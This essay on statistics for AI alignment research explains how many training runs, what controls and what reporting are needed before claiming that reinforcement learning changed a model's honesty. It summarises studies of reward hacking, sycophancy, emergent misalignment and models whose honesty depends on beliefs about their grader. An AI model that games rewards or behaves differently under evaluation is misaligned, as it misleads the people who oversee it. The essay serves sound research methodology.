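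Researchers who train agents to play games or control simulated robots ran into these problems years earlier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm, with identical settings, on a simulated running robot. When the runs were split into two sets of five, their average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms (p = 0.0016). A permutation test comparing two sets of five runs can't give a p-value below about 0.008. The published test averaged over all of training, so it too may have overstated the significance, but the curves were far enough apart to mislead anyone comparing two methods.

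In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two groups of five runs of the same algorithm, each run with a different seed, and found a significant difference (p = 0.031). They also drew pairs of random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm to measure how often standard tests give false positives. With five runs per group, bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed runs, had a false positive rate of about 10% instead of 5%. Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different variances, came closer to 5%. They recommend Welch's test and advise against bootstrapping fewer than 20 runs. The run-level error bars in *Shallow Beliefs* come from bootstrapping four or five runs, so they are probably too narrow, although this doesn't affect the permutation tests.

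Averages can mislead even when they are precise. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Tosch and colleagues (2019) trained agents on five Atari games with ten seeds each and had every trained agent play 100 games. One algorithm's scores on Q*bert had two peaks, and its average of 2,425 was among the least common scores. They therefore recommend publishing the whole distribution.

No single number of seeds suits every task. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of simulated robots, the confidence interval averaged about 90% of the score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten seeds, it was about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest. All these agents learn from random initial weights, and their score is usually the reward that training increases. Their figures are therefore weak evidence about honesty in a language model, but the same statistical principles apply.

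### How many runs a difference needs

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* found out late how large its run-to-run variance was. The team used supervised training to fine-tune a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek, and compared many versions of the data and procedure. It then trained one version three times, changing only the seed. The scores on a Greek reasoning test were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The test measures ability rather than honesty or harm-avoidance. Part of the drop in the second run occurred because the model failed to give its answer in the requested format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other runs.

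To detect a difference Δ between two recipes whose runs have a standard deviation σ, the number of runs of each recipe is about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

The team uses 1.28 instead of 0.84 because it wants 90% power. Detecting the largest effect the team had been interpreting, 6.3 points, then takes about 11 runs of each recipe, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points takes about 40. The team did not have the budget for either number of runs, and it withdrew five conclusions it had already written down.

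Adding a second phase of training lowered the score by about 7 points on average, the one effect on accuracy that survived. The evidence came from 15 separately trained models (permutation test, p = 0.0008). A researcher doesn't always have to repeat one recipe exactly, and can instead train each of several different recipes with and without the same change, so that every run contributes evidence about that change.

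The formula requires a value for σ, which can be estimated only roughly from three runs. If run scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from three runs extends from about 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate, or from 2.3 to 27.7 points here. With those limits, the formula gives anywhere from 3 to about 400 runs of each recipe for the 6.3-point effect. Small pilot studies also tend to underestimate the spread. In an example from Colas and colleagues, a researcher who needed 17 runs per group would have planned only 7 after an unlucky pilot of five.

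Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, uses a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. With that spread, detecting a difference of 5 points between two recipes at 80% power takes 16 runs of each recipe. A difference of 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes nearly 100. Verma warns that the standard deviation must be the one between independent runs. Using the fluctuation between checkpoints of one run, or the standard error from a limited number of questions, would make the result meaningless.

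If measured scores have a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, reaching 80% power takes roughly the following numbers of runs. These numbers allow for estimating the standard deviation from the same runs.

| True difference | Runs to detect a change from the starting model | Runs of each recipe to detect a difference between two recipes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 20 | 37 |
| 4 points | 7 | 10 |
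| 6 points | 5 | 6 |

Comparing two recipes takes more runs than measuring one, because both averages are uncertain. Comparing them on a single scenario takes even more. If the Frame Colleague rates in the study by Golechha and colleagues really vary by 18 points between runs, detecting a 20-point difference between two recipes would take about 14 runs of each.

These calculations assume that runs scatter symmetrically around an average, but the three Greek scores look more like two ordinary runs and one failure. When failure is the concern, it makes more sense to ask how many runs are needed to detect it. By the same calculation that gives the upper limit for rare answers, five runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%, and even ten are compatible with a rate of up to 26%.

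### Designing and analysing repeated runs

The simplest sound analysis is to reduce each run to one number, such as its change in honesty from the starting model, and apply Welch's t-test or a permutation test to those numbers. A few refinements can extract more information from the same runs.

**Shared seeds.** Researchers can train models under both recipes with the same seeds and analyse the difference within each seed, as *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends. As with shared questions, pairing helps only when the scores are positively correlated, so that a seed that gives a high score under one recipe tends to give a high score under the other. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 in a simulated economy. Ginjala and colleagues found something similar in supervised fine-tuning, training the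 speech model with three seeds at each of three audio-compression settings. The seed accounted for 85% of the variation in their main fairness measure and the setting for 8%, so a seed's effect largely carried over from one setting to another.

It is less clear that sharing seeds between recipes helps in reinforcement learning, where two recipes with the same seed soon train on different answers. In the runs by Golechha and colleagues, seed 1 had the higher Frame Colleague rate of the two seeds without the extra prompt and the lower rate with it. If that pattern held generally, sharing seeds would make the comparison less precise than using independent ones. The standard error of the prompt's average effect is 27 points when calculated within seeds, but it would be 19 if the runs were independent. Two seeds are too few to establish that runs sharing a seed are negatively correlated, but this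 result gives no reason to assume a positive correlation either.

Pairing also raises the smallest p-value the permutation test can produce, because the test can only swap labels within each pair. Five pairs allow 2⁵ = 32 arrangements, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six pairs.

To include both runs and questions in a confidence interval, a researcher can resample the runs first and then the questions. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) applies this method to AI agents trained with three seeds and acknowledges that the coverage is only approximate. Resampling three runs with replacement gives only ten different combinations, and on average one draw in nine consists of the same run three times. If the claim extends to new questions, every run in a draw should also keep the same resampled questions. Drawing different questions for each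 run treats variation from the shared questions as though more runs could reduce it.

**Mixed models.** A mixed model uses every checkpoint of every run without treating them as independent:

score = recipe's average at this step + run's offset + run's slope × step + noise

A mixed-effects model estimates how much the offsets and slopes vary between runs, and bases the uncertainty of the recipe's average on that variation. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* uses a version with offsets only. When all runs start from the same model and then diverge, they differ mostly in their slopes, and leaving out that variation would make the average trend look too certain. The usual alternative, clustering the standard errors by run, needs many runs. *GYROval* reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests with a nominal error rate of 5% give false positives 8 to 12%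 of the time.

**Dividing the budget.** *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) derives the best way to divide a fixed budget between prompts and repeated answers. The same result applies to runs and questions, with one answer per question:

questions per run = √( (cost of a run / cost of an answer) × (C + D) / A )

If a run costs as much as 100,000 answers, the variances in the earlier table give an optimum of roughly 3,000 questions per run. Testing then takes about 3% of the money spent on each run. Expensive runs are therefore worth testing thoroughly, but beyond a few thousand questions the money is better spent on another run. The shared question term is a separate reason to have enough different questions.

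Estimating the variances in the formula requires some repetition. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) makes this point about tests of programming ability, where differences between problems can't be separated from randomness in the answers if there is only one answer per problem. Similarly, estimating A requires at least two runs.

Researchers can also try to reduce the variance itself. Verma reports that training with weights compressed to four bits had about a third of the usual standard deviation between seeds, which cut the runs needed for one comparison from 56 to about 7. But compressed training is a different method and may affect honesty differently. Researchers can also adjust each run's score for something in its training log, such as an early loss. In *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (2026), this adjustment made 50 runs as informative as 76 unadjusted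 runs in the best case, but made the comparison less precise when there were fewer than 15 runs.

### When nobody can repeat the run

This standard is realistic for most research, though not for the largest models, because no developer will train one ten times to put an error bar on its honesty. *Shallow Beliefs*, for example, used a 70-billion-parameter model, with runs of 24 steps each and four or five repeats of every condition.

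OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) studied alignment midtraining, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, using three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, a second on the same number of documents about AI systems that behave badly, and a third on neither set. All three then went through supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning, without safety training. The paper describes one run for each condition and mentions no repeats or additional seeds.

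On multiple-choice questions close to the training documents, the three models ranked as expected, with the one trained on good behaviour first and the one trained on bad behaviour last. If the documents had no effect, that order would still occur one time in six, but an earlier study had found the same order, which makes the result more credible. On one broader benchmark, the model trained on bad behaviour scored as more aligned than the one trained on good behaviour. OpenAI suggests that such documents might make alignment failures more salient to the model, but ordinary variation between runs could also produce this result.

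OpenAI reports that the three models' average scores on tests in which they act as agents were "not significantly different". With one run per condition, a significance test can compare only these three models, not the training conditions. If the standard deviation between runs is 3 points, the difference between two models has a standard error of at least 4.2 points, and a true effect of 8 points in either direction would be compatible with equal scores. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, which seems right.

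The same runs provide more evidence about reinforcement learning than about midtraining. OpenAI reports that alignment improved during reinforcement learning on every chat test except one about blackmail. If that holds for all three models, the result comes from three runs with different starting points.

One partial remedy for developers who can't repeat a full run is to start short branches from a shared checkpoint. In *MLToolBench* (2026), three reinforcement learning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model from the same fine-tuned checkpoint scored 48.0, 46.8 and 48.8% on a test of machine-learning tasks. The standard deviation is 1 point and, as the paper notes, it covers only the reinforcement learning stage. Branches from the middle of a run capture even less of the variation, because they share everything before the split. If random changes only added up from step to step, branches lasting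 a tenth of the run would show about a third of the standard deviation between full runs. They could show far less if differences grow through feedback, as they did between steps 20 and 80 in Bottman and Oblomkov's runs.

Training runs on smaller models take less compute to repeat, and they can show whether a recipe's results tend to scatter or split, though not necessarily by how much. When Ginjala and colleagues moved to a model four times as large, results again varied little across seeds on familiar recordings and more on unfamiliar ones, but the range on the unfamiliar ones was 2.7 points instead of 8.6. They used three seeds for the larger model and six for the smaller one, which explains only part of the difference. Simulators such as SimHack use small-model runs to predict larger ones, but so far they have predicted only when cheating starts, not how honest the model remains.

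A developer can also use a run-to-run standard deviation from similar studies. If it is 3 points, the paired standard error for the fall from 92% to 88% rises from 2.2 to 3.7 points, and the 95% interval for the recipe's effect extends from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 3. But borrowed figures are unreliable. Ginjala and colleagues found that the number of seeds needed to detect the same difference fell from five to one when they enlarged and diversified the training data, and they concluded that each setting needs its own estimate.

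It may be more useful to work backwards and calculate how much runs would have to vary for chance to explain the result. Readers can then compare that figure with any evidence from similar recipes. If evaluation noise is close to zero, chance could plausibly explain a 12-point fall only if the standard deviation between runs were above 6 points. A 4-point fall would need a standard deviation of only about 2 points, which is at the low end of what repeated runs have shown.

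The remaining option is to make a narrower claim. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) describes its confidence intervals as "conditional on the trained checkpoints", meaning that they do not include uncertainty from training seeds, and reports the result for each seed separately. Similarly, OpenAI can say that its three models behaved about equally well as agents, but it would need to train each version several more times to say that alignment midtraining makes no difference to how models behave as agents.

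## From a real change to a claim of selection, decay or drift

Ten runs that all lose honesty show that a recipe tends to make models less honest, but not why. The reward may have paid for dishonesty, any further training might have had the same effect, or the answers may have changed in style and misled the judge. A researcher who concludes that the reward selected for dishonesty relies on five premises:

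1. The score changed by more than evaluation noise.
2. The change recurs across runs of the recipe.
3. It is larger than the change in comparable runs without the suspected reward pressure.
4. It reflects the model's conduct and not an artefact of the test.
5. The reward favoured it, so that dishonest answers earned more in training than honest ones.

A claim of decay also needs a real, recurring change in conduct, but the same loss should appear in runs without the reward pressure. A claim of drift needs real changes that differ in direction from run to run.

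### What each explanation predicts for a set of runs

| | Average change | Spread between runs | If the reward ignores honesty | If the reward favours honesty instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Towards whatever earns more | Small if the runs change together, large if they change at different times | No shared change | The change reverses |
| Decay | A loss | Depends on how much the speed of the loss varies | The same loss | The loss continues, unless the reward outweighs it |
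| Drift | Near zero | Grows as training continues | The same spread | A shared gain from the reward, with drift around it |

Averaging can hide drift. Suppose five runs change by +8, −7, +6, −6 and −1 points. The average is zero, so a paper that gives only the average would report that training leaves honesty unchanged, although four of the five models moved by at least 6 points. A researcher could detect this by testing the spread, which means adding up the squared deviations from the average (186 here) and dividing by the variance of the evaluation noise. If each change has a standard error of 2.2 points, the result is about 38, while noise alone would produce a value above 9.5 only 5% of the time with five runs.

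Testing several checkpoints of each run also helps, because evaluation noise stays roughly constant while drift accumulates. If every 100 steps add an independent random change with a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard deviation across runs is 1 point after 100 steps and 3 points after 900. A growing spread doesn't prove drift, though, because runs also move apart when they all lose honesty at different rates.

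Selection can look like drift when researchers measure too early. Suppose a reward eventually lowers honesty by about 30 points in every run, but the fall starts at different times. At step 60, five runs might have changed by −30, −12, +1, −1 and +2 points. The average is −8, with a 95% interval from −25 to +9, and the large spread suggests drift. By step 200, all five have fallen by about 30 points and the spread has almost gone. The two large falls and no large rise at step 60 are some evidence of selection, but five runs are too few to rely on that pattern.

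Selection doesn't always move runs in the same direction either. Near the threshold in Bottman and Oblomkov's puzzles, the same payoffs left some runs mostly honest and others mostly bluffing. To tell selection from drift in such a case, the researcher has to move the payoffs well away from the threshold. The runs should then agree if the reward caused the split, whereas drift would continue much as before.

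### Significant in every run, with no shared direction

With enough answers, even a slight difference between two models exceeds evaluation noise, and a significant result in every run provides little evidence about the reward's effect if the results conflict. Mendi and Bent (2026) encountered this problem in *Why2Speak*, where they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to decide when an assistant should speak or stay silent in a group conversation. One reward depended only on whether the decisions were correct. The other added a bonus intended to make the decisions depend more on the model's written reasoning. The bonus concerns the faithfulness of that reasoning, which is related to honesty but is not a disposition score.

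The dependence gap measures how much the decision depended on the reasoning. It is the rate at which the decision changed when neutral filler replaced the reasoning, minus the rate at which it changed when half of the reasoning was kept. The table gives the gap in percentage points.

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | 4.6 | −7.0 | 11.0 | 2.9 |
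| Correct decisions plus bonus | 8.0 | 11.0 | 6.3 | 8.4 |

Each of the six gaps differs significantly from zero. But a researcher who had only seed 2 would conclude that the bonus raised the gap by 18 points, while one who had only seed 3 would conclude that it lowered the gap by almost 5. The two averages differ by about one standard error. Mendi and Bent therefore treat the training run, rather than the individual test item, as the experimental unit.

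Agreement between runs can also mislead when every run is compared with the same measurement of the starting model. Mendi and Bent measured a gap of 12.6 points for that model, and all six runs have smaller gaps, which looks like decay under both rewards. Six independent changes would all go the same way by chance only 3% of the time, but these six aren't independent. The starting measurement has a standard error of roughly 2.3 points, judging by the published p-value, and if it came out too high, all six runs would look worse by comparison.

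### Five runs against five controls

Control runs remove this problem, because an error in the starting score affects treated and control runs equally. They also show what training does without the suspected pressure.

Suppose five runs with the suspected reward change by −6, −4, −9, −1 and −5 points. Five controls, which differ only in the reward, change by −2, +1, −3, 0 and −1. The averages are −5 and −1, so the difference is −4 points. Its standard error comes from the variances within the two groups, 8.5 and 2.5:

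standard error = √(8.5/5 + 2.5/5) ≈ 1.5 points

Welch's t-test gives a 95% interval from −7.6 to −0.4 (p = 0.035). In a permutation test, 10 of the 252 ways to divide the ten runs produce a difference at least this large, so p = 0.04.

This is reasonable evidence that the fall exceeds evaluation noise, recurs across runs and is larger than in the controls. The standard error already includes noise that differs between runs, because that noise adds to the spread. But the true difference could be anything from barely noticeable to nearly eight points, and the result depends heavily on one run. Without the run that fell by 9 points, the difference would be −3, with an interval from −6.3 to +0.3. The controls also can't show whether some decay is occurring, since their average of −1 has an interval from −3 to +1.

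All ten scores come from the same test, so the treated models may only seem less honest. The scores also don't show that dishonest answers received more reward.

The control is usually the weak point of such a comparison. If the control reward is so easy that every answer in most groups earns it, the advantages in those groups are zero and the model hardly changes. The treated runs would then differ from the controls simply because they trained more. A fairer control keeps the same tasks, number of steps and variation in rewards, and removes only the link between the reward and the suspected behaviour, as Bottman and Oblomkov's lottery did. A single control run isn't enough, because the behaviour can change in a control too, as it did in one control in the replication by Golechha and colleagues.

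### Counting directions instead of averaging

When changes vary widely in size, a researcher can count how many runs moved in each direction. Africa and Mani (2026) used this count as their main measure in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They studied fine-tuning methods that don't use reinforcement learning and that train a model to agree with itself, for example by training it on answers chosen from its own samples. They taught open models one of four kinds of misbehaviour, then applied one of seven consistency methods and measured the misbehaviour again.

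Diverse decoding generates candidate answers in three ways, uses a separate ranking model to choose one, and trains on the chosen answer. It lowered reward hacking by an average of 27.7 points, with a standard deviation of 28.6 points, across about 25 runs (five models with five seeds each). Reward hacking fell in 80% of those runs. The paper's main text gives 74% and an average fall of 21.5 points, probably because it includes two more runs on models with 70 billion parameters, where reward hacking rose under every method tested.

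There is a good case for counting how many runs moved in each direction, because one extreme run can't dominate the result and the direction of a change may depend less on scoring choices than its size does. Africa and Mani rescored 75 runs on emergent misalignment (broad misconduct after narrow training) with different cut-offs on the judge's 100-point scale. Raising the cut-off from 20 to 40 increased the average fall in misalignment from 1.6 to 6.7 points, but misalignment fell in at least 96% of the runs at every cut-off.

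However, counting runs ignores the size of each change. When Africa and Mani trained models on the models' own most probable answers, without selecting among candidates, emergent misalignment fell in 80% of runs, but only by 0.8 points on average. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, fell in only 30% of runs, yet its average also fell slightly. Counting also gives weak evidence when there are few runs. If a score falls in all five runs of a recipe, the two-sided p-value is still 0.06.

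Pooling the seeds of five models is also a problem because the usual test for such counts assumes independent runs. Reward hacking under diverse decoding fell by 61 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 45 in Mistral-7B and 37 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If these are averages over five seeds, the other two models must have risen by about 2 points on average to give the overall average fall of 27.7 points. Differences between models would then account for at least 80% of the variance behind the reported spread of 28.6 points, and the standard deviation between seeds of one model would be at most about 14 points. A claim about models in general has only five observations to support it, and the 95% interval for the average change runs from a fall of 63 points to a rise of 8.

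Africa and Mani also left out runs in which the first stage had failed to produce the misbehaviour. If they used the baseline scores to exclude those runs, some of the remaining runs had high baselines by luck, and their scores would tend to fall when measured again. This can't explain a fall of 28 points, but it could produce one of less than a point.

The models trained on their own most probable answers serve as a control, which is more informative than the count. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points in these runs, so some of the improvement comes from training on the model's own answers in any form. In matched runs, diverse decoding lowered reward hacking by 28.9 points more than the control did. Three of the other methods did no better than the control. Without that comparison, their effects would have been mistaken for effects of consistency.

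### Conduct or artefact

Controls don't protect against an artefact that only the suspected reward produces. Suppose the judge labels 95% of short answers honest but only 80% of long ones, at every checkpoint. If a reward raises the share of long answers from 20% to 47%, the honesty score falls from 92% to 88% even though the rates for short and long answers haven't changed. This fall would appear in all the treated runs but none of the controls.

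Comparing answers of similar length makes the fall disappear, but that may be the wrong correction. Long answers may contain more false statements, and if so, a model that writes more long answers has become less honest. The adjustment shows that the change is associated with length, but people still have to read some of the long answers to check whether the judge scored them correctly.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found a length effect in their training data. They used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. To track misalignment, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each, and a judge rated the answers. The risky advice quickly produced misaligned answers, but about 40 examples of safe advice removed most of them. The second round of risky advice had little effect,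 so a small amount of safe advice seemed to give lasting protection.

Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. The experiment doesn't show whether length had changed the model's behavior or only the judge's ratings. Either way, the safe and risky answers in the original comparison differed in length as well as safety. They report no repeated seeds, so run-to-run variance may explain part of the effect of matching lengths.

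A test result can also depend on what the model believes about its grader. In the run that Højmark and colleagues studied, honesty came to depend more strongly on those beliefs. The model really does behave that way during the test, but it may behave differently when it expects a different grader.

### Whether the reward paid for the change

Training on a reward can lower honesty even if the reward doesn't favour dishonest answers, for example by causing larger weight updates that disturb many behaviours at once. To check whether it does favour them, researchers can label a sample of answers from the training logs as honest or dishonest and compare the average advantages of the two kinds. Suppose a group has four dishonest answers and four honest ones. Three of the dishonest answers and two of the honest ones earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.625, so before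 any rescaling the dishonest answers have an average advantage of +0.125 and the honest ones −0.125. If this pattern holds over many groups, the updates favour dishonesty. The sample has to include early training, before the less successful kind of answer becomes rare.

A claim of selection needs more than evidence that bad behaviour sometimes receives reward. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 programming tasks, with five seeds for each of two rewards. The leaky reward used the tasks' original tests, about three per task, which some wrong programs pass. The hardened reward used about a hundred other tests per task. The study measures faulty code and ability, not honesty.

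The leaky reward rewarded wrong programs throughout training, but their share of the rewarded programs showed no upward trend over 400 steps. When a right and a wrong program in the same group both pass, they have the same advantage, so the update doesn't favour the wrong one. In about 12% of the groups with any pass, only wrong programs passed. Zhang also sampled programs from untrained models and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On 9 of the 11 tasks that most persistently produced rewarded errors, the task's typical mistake was already at least as common in these programs as in the trained models' rewarded errors.

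Zhang calls this "selection of pre-existing error modes", meaning that the tests let through mistakes the model was already making. This differs from a disposition changing because the reward favours it, since the share of rewarded mistakes didn't grow. New 800-step runs on two other models showed no growth either, although for one model the analysis would probably have missed a rise of four points.

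Africa and Mani looked for a similar link between misconduct and high scores, because a method that trains on the highest-scoring candidate can select for misconduct only if the two go together. In most cases, the rate of misconduct differed by less than 10 points between low-scoring and high-scoring answers. They conclude that training on the model's own answers, more than the choice between candidates, drives most of the changes. This explanation fits diverse decoding less well than the other methods, because diverse decoding exceeded the control by a large margin.

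The test also has to measure the behaviour that earns the reward. Mendi and Bent give a bonus for a correct decision that would have been different if the reasoning had been cut short. Their dependence gap subtracts the rate at which cutting the reasoning short changes the decision, so a model that learned to earn the bonus could end up with a smaller gap.

A clear difference in advantage between honest and dishonest answers can still be indirect. Dishonest answers may get more reward because they sound confident, and the reward may favour confidence whether or not the answer is honest. Researchers can separate the effects of honesty and confidence by changing only the reward for honesty and training again. If honesty declines less as its reward rises, and increases once honest answers get the most reward, then the reward for honesty controls the direction of change. Decay and drift don't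 predict this pattern.

### Limiting the analyst's choices

Every premise involves choices that can change a result. With three judges, two rules for hedged replies, two reasoning settings, three ways to pick the final checkpoint and two ways to treat unfinished answers, researchers can analyze the same runs in 72 ways. Once the checkpoints exist, each additional analysis takes very little extra work.

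Anchoring is the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) reports that the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, depending on which of 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and analysis rules was used. Vaccaro recommends preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and methods before they collect data.

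Zhang's study is an example from reinforcement learning. Before the main runs, Zhang fixed the number of seeds, the number of steps and a margin of 1.5 points for the harm that the leaky reward might do to performance on new tasks, so the margin couldn't be widened later to fit the result. The models trained with the hardened reward ended 0.20 points ahead of those trained with the leaky reward, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Six ways of calculating the interval gave upper limits between 0.70 and 1.07 points, all below the margin, so the conclusion didn't depend on the method.

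Zhang found a more striking result after seeing the data. On 47 new tasks whose original tests were leaky, the hardened reward led by 1.6 points, and it led in all five seeds. Zhang labelled this finding exploratory and repeated the analysis with all 106 valid definitions of the affected tasks. The lead was positive in 98% of them, and the original definition ranked 43rd by strength of evidence, so Zhang hadn't picked the most favourable one. But many of the definitions cover nearly the same tasks, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than 106 separate confirmations. After correction for the search, the p-values were between 0.09 and 0.39, and in a second model the difference went the other way. Zhang says the correction is too lenient because it ignores other choices, such as which checkpoint to test.

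Zhang also disclosed two failed attempts to validate the rules for labelling programs as truly wrong. Zhang later calculated that the second attempt had only about a 1% chance of success from the start. Zhang then examined all 2,821 rewarded programs in question instead of a sample. As the rules improved, the share that counted as truly wrong fell from 69% to 48%. Each revision could only lower that share, and so could only weaken the more dramatic claim.

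Preregistration doesn't stop a researcher from trying many analyses in private and registering the one that worked, so Vaccaro's template also includes the history of pilot tests. Any single registered analysis is also somewhat arbitrary. A researcher can address this by registering a set of analyses and a rule for combining them. The set has to be well chosen, but *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that most studies of this kind don't justify the alternatives they include. It also cites research on why analysts reach different results, where the choices that researchers had identified explained only 2.6% of the variation. A long list of documented choices may therefore still miss most of what causes results to vary.

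### What a paper should report

A paper that claims reinforcement learning changed a model's honesty or harm-avoidance should give at least the following:

- **Runs.** The number of independent runs of each recipe, what the seed controlled, and every run that crashed, stopped early or was left out, with the reason.
- **Scores.** The score of the starting model and of each tested checkpoint in every run, with the number of answers that changed in each direction.
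- **Test.** The number of separate questions, the answers per question, the temperature, the reasoning setting, the token limit, the judge and the definition of an honest or harmless answer.
- **Sensitivity.** The result of a null test and the minimum detectable change.
- **Spread.** A graph with every run visible, as Jose and Stastny provide, along with the standard deviation between runs and an interval that treats the run as the unit.
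- **Controls.** The same figures for repeated control runs, and an account of everything that differed between them and the treated runs.
- **Artefacts.** The length of the answers at each checkpoint, and the labels that a second judge or human readers gave to answers that changed.
- **Link to the reward.** For a claim of selection, the average advantage of honest and dishonest training answers, or the effect of changing what honesty earns.
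- **Choices.** What the researchers fixed before seeing the scores, and how many traits, checkpoints and analyses they examined.
- **Scope.** Whether the claim concerns one checkpoint, one run or the recipe.
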